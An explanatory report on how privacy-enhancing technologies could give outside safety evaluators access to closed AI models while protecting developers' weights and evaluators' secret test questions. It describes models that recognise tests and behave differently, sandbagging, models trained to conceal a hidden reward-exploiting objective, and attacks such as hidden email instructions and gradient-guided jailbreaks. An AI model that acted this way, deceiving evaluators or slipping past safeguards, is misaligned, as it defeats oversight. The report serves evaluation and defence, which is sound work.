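# Privacy-enhancing technologies for giving safety researchers access to confidential AI models and data

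## Who shares what, and the tools that can protect it

Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) let someone learn an agreed result from data without seeing the data itself. They come mostly from cryptography and statistics, and their designers meant them to protect personal records. The US Census Bureau, for instance, added calibrated noise to the 2020 census results so that nobody could match the published figures to a particular person. More recently, researchers have proposed using PETs to protect the inner workings of commercial AI models.

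A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, runs on weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and the code can run the model, so the leading developers keep the weights of their strongest models private. Customers can use these "closed" models only through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions and receive replies.

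Outside evaluators test these models for dangers that the developer may have missed or may prefer not to find. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe a young field of such evaluators. The field includes METR, which measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals. Governments also do this work. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

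Suppose that such an institute wants to know whether a closed model gives dangerous biological help, such as usable advice on making a pathogen spread more easily, and whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested. If its behavior does change, a clean result on the biology test means little, because the model may refuse or underperform only during the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, showed in testing.

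The institute also has to protect its unpublished test questions, some of which would reveal dangerous information. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a sound test must protect both sides, and that current methods neglect the evaluator's side in particular. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (August 2026), in every earlier test either the developer had to risk sending out its model or the evaluator had to risk showing the test to the developer. OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds software to avoid this choice, so it has a stake in the claim, but the dilemma itself is clear. The model's users also have an interest, since an evaluator may want to study their conversations.

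### What a developer could share

The two questions call for different material, and a developer holds several kinds.

- Replies show whether the model answers a question about a pathogen, refuses it or gets it wrong. Logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it picks one, show how close it came to replying differently. With them the institute could calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer instead of asking a thousand times and counting.
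- Internals are everything the model computes on the way to a reply: the weights, the activations (intermediate numbers for one input) and the gradients (how the result would shift if the numbers inside changed slightly). Activations might reveal a pattern that marks a prompt as a test even where the reply gives no sign of it.
- Training data tell the institute what the model may have learned, for example how much hazardous biology slipped past the developer's filters.
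- Usage records, the logs of what users and agents asked a deployed model and what it did, show its conduct when nobody was running a test.
- Internal test results let the institute compare its findings with the developer's and see whether a low score reflects a real limit or a weak test.

Charnock and colleagues add two more kinds: the settings the model runs under and the details of its safeguards. One example is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before each conversation. If the model fails a biology question, the prompt may show that it declined because it was instructed to, not because it lacked the knowledge.

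### Three levels of access

Evaluators commonly distinguish black-box access (the model's replies only), grey-box access (some internals, or the ability to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further) and white-box access (all internals), but definitions vary. Hurel and colleagues count training data and development documents as part of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to study it separately, then combine the three into access levels (AL).

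| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box, minimal information | Read replies and written-out reasoning; query versions from earlier in training and a version without refusal training; switch safety filters off | Sensitive topics in the training data, system prompt, available tools, brief statements about internal tests, an outline of the safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 |
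| AL2: grey-box, substantial information | Also fine-tune on its own data, change how the model picks tokens, see token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also tool and sampling settings, and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 |
| AL3: white-box, comprehensive information | Also read and change activations, gradients and logits; fine-tune towards a goal of its own choosing; examine the filters directly | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 |

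Even AL1 gives more access than "black-box" suggests, because it includes a model without refusal training. The institute needs such a model for its biology question, to see what the model knows when it doesn't refuse. AL3 suits the question about behaviour under test better, because it lets the institute look at activations. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. They suggest AL3 for large jumps in capability, and for cases where privacy-preserving tools can reliably support it.

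The three levels are based on one interpretation of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. That can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match one level to each standard, and concede that others may read the Code differently. None of the levels includes usage records, so an institute with full AL3 access could still know nothing about how the model behaves with its users.

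### Structured transparency

An access level describes how much an evaluator gets, but not what the evaluator can do with the material afterwards or whether either side can verify the other's claims. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a vocabulary for these questions. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. Examples include a secret paper ballot and a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns that a bag is safe but nothing else about its contents.

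Three obstacles make such arrangements hard, and all arise in the biology case. The first is that shared information can be copied. If the developer hands over its weights for one test, the institute, or anyone who steals them from it, can run the model on anything indefinitely. Information is also bundled together, so a transcript that supports a test score also reveals the secret questions. The usual remedy is a trusted third party that sees everything, but that party then knows more than either side and must itself be overseen. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, add a fourth obstacle, the edit problem, in which whoever holds the information can alter it before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell.

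Against these obstacles Trask and colleagues set five properties.

*Input privacy* means that only the owner of each input to a computation sees it. In the example, the institute never receives the weights and the developer never reads the questions.

*Output privacy* means that no one can work out the underlying data from the released result. The institute might receive a count of dangerous answers and a few agreed statistics. Releasing token probabilities for every reply would be riskier because, as Charnock and colleagues note, an evaluator can use them to reconstruct details of the model's architecture. The developer, likewise, should not be able to guess the questions from a list of scores.

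*Input verification* gives each side evidence that the test used the right material. The institute, for example, wants to know that it tested the version the developer plans to sell and not a safer one.

*Output verification* gives evidence that the agreed test code ran, unaltered, on all the questions. Bluemke and colleagues think it is needed mainly when the parties compete. A developer whose release date depends on the score is in a similar position.

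*Flow governance* determines who can change the arrangement. A run might need approval from both the institute and the developer, so that neither can reuse the set-up for another purpose on its own.

Privacy and verification conflict, because the simplest way to check something is to look at it. Not every case needs all five properties. Trask and colleagues think that a scheme for pooling household energy data could do without verification, since nobody there gains by cheating. It would be harder to do without it in the biology test. Even all five together would not settle the institute's second question. They can establish that the right model answered the right questions, but a model that recognises tests would pass every check and still act differently afterwards. To study that, the institute needs activations or usage records, so more material has to be protected than in a test of replies.

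### The technologies

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, in *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023), describes eight tools.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Remote attestation, a report signed by the chip, lets an outsider check which software the enclave is running. Secure multi-party computation lets parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. Private set intersection, a special form of it, finds the entries two lists share; the institute could use it to check whether its questions had leaked word for word into the training data. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

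The remaining three tools come from statistics and machine learning. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise so that a result hardly depends on any one person's data. Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay with their owners, who send back only updates to the model. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns of real ones.

| Technology | What it hides | From whom | What one must trust |
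|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Data and code during processing | The machine's owner and its other software | The chip's design, the maker's signing keys and the code inside |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's input | The other parties | That too few parties collude to rebuild an input |
| Private set intersection | Entries the lists do not share | The other party | That both sides enter their real lists |
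| Homomorphic encryption | The data under computation | Whoever runs the computation | The holder of the secret key |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except the truth of the statement | Whoever checks the proof | A correct protocol and error-free code |
| Differential privacy | Any one person's contribution | Whoever receives the result | Usually the body that holds the real data and adds the noise |
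| Federated learning | The raw training records | The coordinator and other participants | That the adjustments do not give the records away |
| Synthetic data | The real records | Whoever receives the artificial ones | The body that generates them, and that they do not reproduce real people |

As the last column shows, every tool still requires trusting someone. An institute that accepts an enclave's attestation, for example, relies on a chip company's word instead of the developer's.

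No tool in the table supplies all five properties either. According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enclaves, multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs provide input privacy, and homomorphic encryption does so in some cases, but only differential privacy, of the eight tools, provides output privacy by itself. An enclave could protect the weights perfectly during computation and still reveal them in its output if the approved code printed them. Trask and colleagues list federated learning among the tools for input privacy, but the ICO says it provides neither input nor output privacy unless combined with other methods.

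Differential privacy was developed for data protection and limits what a result reveals about any one person. That suits usage records, which cover many people, but it does not by itself hide the size of a model or the wording of a question about a pathogen. For these secrets, output privacy depends largely on egress control, which means rules and checks on what may leave the protected environment and how much of it.

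### Ordinary security, redaction and contracts

Developers still protect secrets with the ordinary security methods they used before they knew of PETs, which control who has access. Charnock and colleagues list encrypted file transfer, accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file and supervised reading rooms on the developer's premises. These methods keep out people without permission, but anyone permitted to use the data can generally see them. The survey *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2024) distinguishes PETs as protecting data in use, while someone is computing on them. An ordinary API falls between ordinary security and PETs, since it keeps the weights on the developer's servers but shows the developer the institute's questions.

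Redaction means removing the sensitive parts of a document and sharing the rest. It works when the sensitive parts can be separated from the useful ones. Trask and colleagues give the example of a medical scan, where deleting whatever might identify the patient can destroy what a cancer researcher needs. Transcripts of biology tests pose the same problem, because an expert judging an answer must read the same details that make it dangerous. Readers may also be able to work out what was redacted by combining the remaining text with other sources.

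Under a confidentiality agreement, by contrast, the evaluator sees the material and promises not to disclose it. If the evaluator breaks that promise, the developer can sue, but only after the damage is done and only if the developer finds out. Bluemke and colleagues make the same point about open-source licences, where the right to sue neither prevents a forbidden use nor guarantees that the owner learns of it. An enclave that never releases the weights prevents the evaluator from leaking them.

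Organisations that use PETs still need contracts. The Information Commissioner's Office recommends a strong contractual framework for multi-party computation because the method's privacy protection fails if enough parties collude. It also warns that personal data processed with a PET usually remain personal data and carry the same legal duties. In *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025), the OECD recommends combining PETs to make up for their separate weaknesses, but acknowledges that balancing usefulness, efficiency and ease of use is still hard.

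These technologies also do not oblige a developer to take part. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) describe the basic procedure in OpenMined's software: a researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. In the deployments they had seen, the owner could turn down any question, so a developer that did not want to know about its model's biology capabilities, or did not want others to know, could decline.

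## What developers and evaluators each need to hide and to know

Whether a developer will allow an outside test depends partly on what the test would expose. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne use set notation to define where the interests of developers and evaluators conflict.

### The mutual privacy problem

Call the developer D and the outside evaluator E. Each has a private set and a required set.

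- The private set, P, is the part of a party's own information that it wants to keep from the other party.
- The required set, R, is the part of the *other* party's information that it may demand in order to carry out the evaluation or to allow it.

There is a privacy problem if the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide (P_D ∩ R_E is not empty) or the developer needs something the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_D is not empty). If both are true, the parties have a mutual privacy problem. "Information" here includes know-how, access to a model or dataset, and assurances, such as evidence that a secret has stayed secret.

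For the institute's two questions, about dangerous biology and about behaviour under test, the sets might look like this.

| | Developer | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to hide (P) | Weights and activations, architecture, training methods, training data, a version without safeguards, how the biology filters work | The questions, the answer key, the scoring method, the signs by which it judges whether the model has noticed a test |
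| Needs from the other side (R) | Assurance that the institute stays within the agreed limits and stores securely whatever it receives | The exact model version, a version without safeguards, token probabilities, activations, a way to check the training data for its questions |

P_D and R_E overlap, since activations, training data and the version without safeguards appear in both. P_E and R_D overlap less directly. The developer needs to know that the institute is running the agreed test and not, say, using the unprotected model to plan an attack. The easiest way to find out is to watch what the institute types, but Bucknall and colleagues concede that this gives the developer only an indirect need to see the questions, such as one about a pathogen.

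If the developer could get its assurance without seeing the questions, P_E ∩ R_D would be empty and half the problem would be solved. Part of the other half already has a simple solution. The institute needs to know which version it tested, and the developer could identify each version with an arbitrary serial number that doesn't describe the model.

### Why developers keep secrets

Bucknall and colleagues cited an estimate in early 2025 that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without paying for that training. Governments and developers also increasingly treat weight theft as a national security issue. The version without safeguards is the most sensitive because it will help with requests that the commercial version refuses.

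Architecture and training methods are know-how that developers want to keep from rivals. Better algorithms have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, so a rival that learns a developer's methods saves a great deal of money. OpenAI described the architecture of GPT-3 in its 2020 paper but left such details out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing the competitive landscape. Some of these secrets are small enough for an evaluator to remember and carry to another company without copying a file. FlashAttention, a published method that speeds up one of the main calculations in a language model by a claimed 7.6 times, is an idea of that size. Developers guard how a model uses extra computation on hard questions for the same reason, and they may withhold token probabilities too.

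Describing the safeguards would help people get around them. If the institute's report listed the words that set off the biology filter, readers could avoid them.

Developers may want to hide training data because it is expensive to collect, particularly when people have rated or written the examples, or because it may contain personal information that they cannot lawfully hand over. Some also want to avoid copyright lawsuits, which are harder to bring over a dataset that no outsider can inspect. A developer may also prefer to be vague about model versions so that it can submit a cautious one for testing and sell a more useful one. The formal definition includes in P_D whatever the developer wishes to hide, regardless of motive. A technology that protects everything in P_D would therefore protect evidence of wrongdoing along with trade secrets, unless the two sides agree beforehand which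 secrets deserve protection.

### Why evaluators keep secrets

If a model's training data includes a test question, a correct answer may show only that the model has memorized it. Researchers call this contamination. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate it with an early study of GPT-4, in which the model drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive given that people have posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, any of which may have been in the model's training data.

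Contamination can distort a test for dangerous knowledge in either direction. A model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is. But developers want a low score, so the greater worry is that a developer trains the model to refuse the institute's specific questions without removing the underlying knowledge. The institute would then report the model as safe, even though it would still answer a user who phrased the questions differently.

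Some questions contain hazardous information. For example, the institute has to write down most of a laboratory protocol to ask whether a model can correct a specific error in it. Leaking these questions would do harm even if no developer trained on them.

Evaluators also have reason to hide how they score a test. A developer that knows the scoring method can raise its score without improving what the test is meant to measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the institute checks a biology filter only by the share of dangerous questions it catches, the developer could get an excellent score by blocking nearly every biology question, which would make the product useless.

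In the best-known precedent, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in 2015 of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Outside the test, the software made the emission controls less effective. Its inputs precisely matched the official test procedure, and Bucknall and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that Volkswagen needed to know the procedure in detail to write the software.

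An AI developer usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model, and the model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer could send the evaluator's requests to a different version. Keeping the test questions secret does not prevent this, so the evaluator also needs input verification of the model version.

### How access could go wrong

Hurel and colleagues report on what developers fear from outside access to closed models. They group the dangers into seven categories and give real cases for each. Their report came out of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The taskforce drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, evaluators and security specialists, and held three workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project.

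| Risk | What happens | A case from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's replies (distillation) | OpenAI's statement in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | The US indictment of a former Google employee for stealing AI trade secrets |
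| Model manipulation | Someone changes the model itself, for example by poisoning its training data or removing its safeguards | WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals built on an openly available model |
| Safety bypass | Someone tricks an unchanged model into ignoring its safeguards | EchoLeak, a flaw through which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake or weak protection lets sensitive material out | The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 |
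| Credential compromise | Someone uses another person's login details | The theft of access tokens from a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the agreed period and someone exploits it | A folder of training guidance that an Anthropic contractor left open to anyone |

Hurel and colleagues then use a matrix to rate how much each kind of access an evaluator might receive contributes to each of these risks, and to the possible outcome that someone uses the model as a weapon. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means that the access clearly helps, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly.

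Ordinary querying gets a medium rating for model theft, because someone who collects enough replies can train an imitation model on them. Reading the model's internals gets a high rating for the same risk, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. Access to evaluation data and results gets a high rating for accidental exposure, because a careless release would reveal sensitive findings and test methods. The taskforce considers permission to change the internals the most dangerous kind of access overall.

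The LLaMA leak shows how accidental exposure can happen. In February 2023 Meta sent the model to approved researchers without restricting what they could do with the files. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class the leak as an accident on Meta's part, although somebody must have chosen to upload the files. Meta had vetted the recipients, but this did not help once a copy was circulating. If the researchers had been able to use the weights without receiving them, they would have had no copy to upload.

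The ratings are expert judgements, which the taskforce calls "merely indicative", and they do not estimate how often anything happens. A high rating for reading internals means that such access would help a thief, not that evaluators are likely to steal. Most of the cases in the table involve competitors, criminals, employees or contractors, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not necessarily specific to outside evaluation. In their overview of the report, they recommend that developers not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation.

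The matrix also has no column for the danger that a developer reads the evaluator's questions, and some of the remedies would make that danger worse. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing the evaluator's sessions to guard against model theft, and having the developer review patterns in the evaluator's queries to guard against capability reconstruction. Both are sensible ways to protect the developer's model, but they also show the developer what the institute is asking.

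### The argument for protecting both sides

The case that Bucknall and colleagues make can be set out in four steps.

1. An outside evaluation is worth relying on only if the evaluator had enough access, and if the developer could not tailor the model to the test.
2. Developers have strong reasons to withhold much of what evaluators need, and because outside tests are mostly voluntary, a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away.
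3. A developer that sees the questions or the method is able to tailor the model to them.
4. An evaluation that exposes the developer will therefore tend to get too little access, while one that exposes the evaluator gives a result that outsiders cannot fully trust.

Hence their conclusion that protecting both sides is necessary.

There is good evidence that developers withhold information from evaluators. Hurel and colleagues cite a September 2025 UK government paper, according to which firms that check AI systems struggle to get the information they need, partly because developers worry about commercial secrets and security. The concern that developers might tailor models to an evaluator's questions rests on opportunity and motive. Bucknall and colleagues name no AI developer that trained a model on an evaluator's secret questions, and the Volkswagen case is an analogy. But the concern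 holds without a proven case of cheating, because as long as the institute cannot tell whether the developer kept its questions, neither the institute nor its report's readers can rule out that the score reflects tailoring.

"Necessary" is too strong a word for some evaluations. If the institute makes up its questions during a conversation with the model, it has no fixed test to protect, although its approach may still be worth hiding. Bucknall and colleagues say that not every secret on their list matters in every evaluation. The argument is strongest for a fixed set of questions that an evaluator wants to reuse on many models over several years, because one leak spoils all the later comparisons.

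The fact that these tests are voluntary also explains why evaluators' needs get less attention. An institute that insists on keeping its questions secret may lose its access altogether. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written law could reverse the imbalance and force developers to open their models in ways that endanger the weights.

### Should evaluators work in the open?

Some people would object that secret tests are bad science, because hiding the questions keeps anyone from noticing that the answer key is wrong or that the test measures something trivial. Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling, but answer that openness is a matter of degree. They suggest that an independent body could accredit competent evaluators, and that evaluators could publish more about harmless subjects than about those related to national security.

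Testers of AI models are already partly open about their work. According to *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, keeps some of its puzzles secret but publishes its testing code, discloses its donors and has an independent academic panel review its methods. The panel does not check every result. Accreditation would likewise show that an institute is competent in general, but not that a particular answer key is correct. A second institute, bound to the same secrecy, could check the key. Partial openness therefore works for questions, which reviewers can inspect without publishing them. It works less well for scoring methods, because the more an evaluator publishes about its method, the easier the method becomes to game.

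Another objection is that developers know their models best and could help if they saw what the evaluator was doing. Anthropic staff made this point in 2023 about an audit by METR. After reading the final report, they realised they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can give the evaluator more access and information instead. The evaluator may spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but they think its independence may well be worth the extra time.

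That works for general knowledge about the model. Anthropic, for example, could explain which prompt formats bring out its model's full ability without seeing any test questions. It works less well for mistakes that only someone who sees the test would spot, such as an instruction that confuses the model and lowers its score. The institute could preserve some of the benefit by showing the developer a few sample questions it does not intend to use, or by going through the test with the developer afterwards and then retiring it. Bucknall and colleagues do not mention that giving evaluators more information also increases the overlap between what they receive and what the developer wants to hide, so protecting the evaluator in this way depends on better protection for the developer.

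### Promises not to keep the questions

Most evaluators use closed models through the developer's API, so the developer receives every prompt and could keep a copy. Many companies that handle sensitive data ask for zero data retention, a promise to discard prompts and replies once the request is complete. OpenAI makes this promise to eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and adds that it does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

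When Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025, it was unclear whether developers applied their promise of zero retention to outside evaluations, and whether an evaluator could verify that they kept it. An evaluator can't tell from the outside whether a server has deleted a question or stored it.

The ARC Prize Foundation deals with this uncertainty by dividing its secret puzzles into two sets. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version of its test has 120 "semi-private" tasks, which have passed through commercial APIs and may have leaked, and 120 private tasks, which are in theory free of leakage. The foundation tests the leading commercial models only on the semi-private tasks. It requires zero data retention from every provider but still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the test about once a year. It also compares scores on the secret and public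 tasks, since a narrowing gap could mean that the secret tasks have leaked.

These precautions limit the damage from a leak but do not remove its cause. A narrowing gap can reveal a leak only after it has affected the scores. Replacing the tasks works for the foundation's puzzles because they are harmless and the foundation can keep producing them. The institute's biology questions are harder to replace because few experts can write them, and a leaked question that describes a dangerous procedure remains dangerous after the institute retires it.

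This conflict arose in practice in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that the company would keep prompts and replies for 30 days for its most capable models, including for customers who previously had zero retention. Some attacks show up only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. In the formal definition, R_D now included a month of the evaluator's prompts. The newsletter The Batch reports in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that the ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, one of the models concerned, because doing so would have exposed its private test set. Other evaluators also withheld their secret prompts.

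By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system had flagged possible harm, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. These limits protect an evaluator of dangerous capabilities less than an ordinary customer, because a long series of similar questions about pathogens looks very much like the misuse that the system exists to catch. Anthropic also exempts material under safety investigation from the usual deletion. Unless the evaluator and Anthropic make a special arrangement, the most hazardous questions are the ones that reviewers are most likely to read and to keep for longer than 30 days.

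Both companies have since looked for ways to detect misuse without holding the records. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI began testing a system in August that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company a narrow warning signal without the underlying prompts. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a plan to store such records in the customer's cloud. Until that system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts from Anthropic's system go to the customer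 and nobody at Anthropic reads them.

Giving the developer a warning signal instead of the prompts would shrink the overlap between P_E and R_D, because the developer would get its assurance and the evaluator would keep its questions private. But these systems mainly change where the records are stored. The model still has to process the prompts, and if it does so on ordinary servers the developer controls, the evaluator has to trust that no other copy exists.

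Bucknall and colleagues suggest that future work might give evaluators a cryptographic guarantee that an API's operator is not logging their questions, but they knew of nobody working on this. They also consider a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give it some control, and both sides would have to trust it. Secure enclaves are another approach, and in the double-blind pilot that OpenMined described in August 2026, Google DeepMind could not see the evaluators' prompts or the model's replies.

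## How much access studies of capability and controllability need

Even if the institute can keep its questions secret, it still has to decide how much of the model it needs to see. One of its two questions, whether the model gives dangerous help with biology, calls for a study of capability, meaning the most that anyone could get the model to do. The other, whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested, calls for a study of controllability, meaning how far people can steer, oversee, correct and stop it.

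### Finding the most a model can do

A model may fail a biology test because the evaluator asked badly. Capability studies therefore depend on elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists five ways to do this: writing better prompts, adjusting the settings that govern how the model picks tokens, fine-tuning it on questions from the subject, breaking through its safeguards, and building software around it so that it can use tools or rework its answers. AISI admitted that it was still a long way from being able to claim that its elicitation came close to what a determined user might achieve.

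AISI's access requests follow from this list. It wants both the version without refusal training, which it calls "helpful-only", and the version meant for release. It also wants to fine-tune the model and switch the safety filters on and off, but it does not ask for activations or gradients. Finally, it asks to talk regularly with the developer's own testers, who know how to get the best performance from the model.

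Counting replies works badly when a dangerous answer is rare. If the institute asks one question 1,000 times and never gets the dangerous answer, it can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the answer turns up less than about 0.3% of the time, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. Users of a popular model might ask the question far more often than that. With logits, the institute can instead multiply the probability of each token given the ones before it:

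P(answer) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

The product covers only one exact wording, and people can describe a laboratory step in many ways, so the method suits short answers best.

Evaluators can also use fine-tuning to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only stopped the model from showing it. If the ability remains, a little further training can bring it back. Charnock and colleagues consider this test especially valuable for models that users can fine-tune themselves. They also describe a kind of help that requires much less from the developer. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement reveals almost nothing about the model, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word for it.

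### Finding out how a model tends to behave

In a controllability study, the evaluator examines the model's tendencies, such as whether it pursues undisclosed aims, misleads the people it works for, behaves differently when it recognises a test, or accepts correction. A deceptive model's replies may hide these tendencies, so the evaluator may want activations, details of how the developer trained the model, and records of what agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) have done.

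The two kinds of study overlap when a model deliberately underperforms in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

### The case against relying on replies

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside evaluators had examined the leading closed models only through their replies and limited documentation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough, and the debate over access has since largely started from that argument.

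Questioning a model can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every prompt. The result depends on which prompts the evaluator thinks of. The evaluator also can't tell from a reply which part of the system produced it. When a chatbot refuses a question about a pathogen, the model may have refused, or a filter may have stopped the question before it reached the model. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited use, because language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer.

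An evaluator with access to a model's internals can search more efficiently, because gradients show which changes to a prompt would move the model towards a forbidden answer, and software can follow them instead of guessing. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had developed on open models and then tried on the closed ones. This supports their case for white-box methods, but it also means that an evaluator without white-box access can get some of the same benefit by developing attacks on models that anyone can download.

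Activations can also provide evidence that a model lacks a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An evaluator who sees only replies can look for bias in examples, but one who has activations can train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into groups, to predict from them whether the user has come across as liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this accurately, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter users this way. The institute could similarly train a classifier to distinguish test prompts from ordinary prompts, although one classifier's failure would not prove that a better one would also fail.

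Casper and colleagues also ask for access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results, which they call outside-the-box access. This access helps evaluators study correction. For instance, they can better judge whether a developer has fixed a fault if they have the versions of the model from before and after the fix and the examples that the developer used to retrain it.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and in their view yields results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That last advantage may not hold for a model that recognises tests, though it does for a credit-scoring program, which treats an auditor's query like any other. Cen and Alur do not settle when an evaluator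 needs more than the model's replies, and Casper and colleagues concede that even full access does not guarantee a rigorous audit.

White-box work can also be done without a copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues compare what evaluators can do at each level of access. An interface that runs the evaluators' calculations on the developer's servers would support every attack on their list, as well as fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms. The only thing evaluators could not do is copy the weights.

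### Searching for a hidden objective

Casper and colleagues reasoned from what each technique can do. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues compared investigators with different access in an "auditing game". *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The organisers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The training material included invented documents describing about fifty of these flaws, such as a supposed preference for replies that end with film recommendations. Four teams of people then investigated the model.

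*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective, while the team limited to an API did not. This is direct evidence that access can determine whether an investigation succeeds, but it comes from one model and a handful of teams. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered. The training data may also have been unusually revealing, since the documents described the flaws outright. An aim that a model picked up by accident might leave no such evidence in the data.

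The replication, on an open model with 70 billion parameters, suggests that internals can help even without the training data. Two simple black-box techniques drew information about the flaws from the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but almost nothing from the replica. Sheshadri and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler patterns. One pattern became active when the replica exploited a flaw, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers had not run a new game, so they were unsure whether the pattern would have led a team to the objective.

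Black-box methods did better in a larger experiment. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and not to confess when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with 13 different sets of tools, 16 times per set, and succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, and raised the rate above 50%. Tools that read a model's internals helped mainly with the easier models, although one raised the success rate from 0% to 88% on some models that quietly opposed AI regulation.

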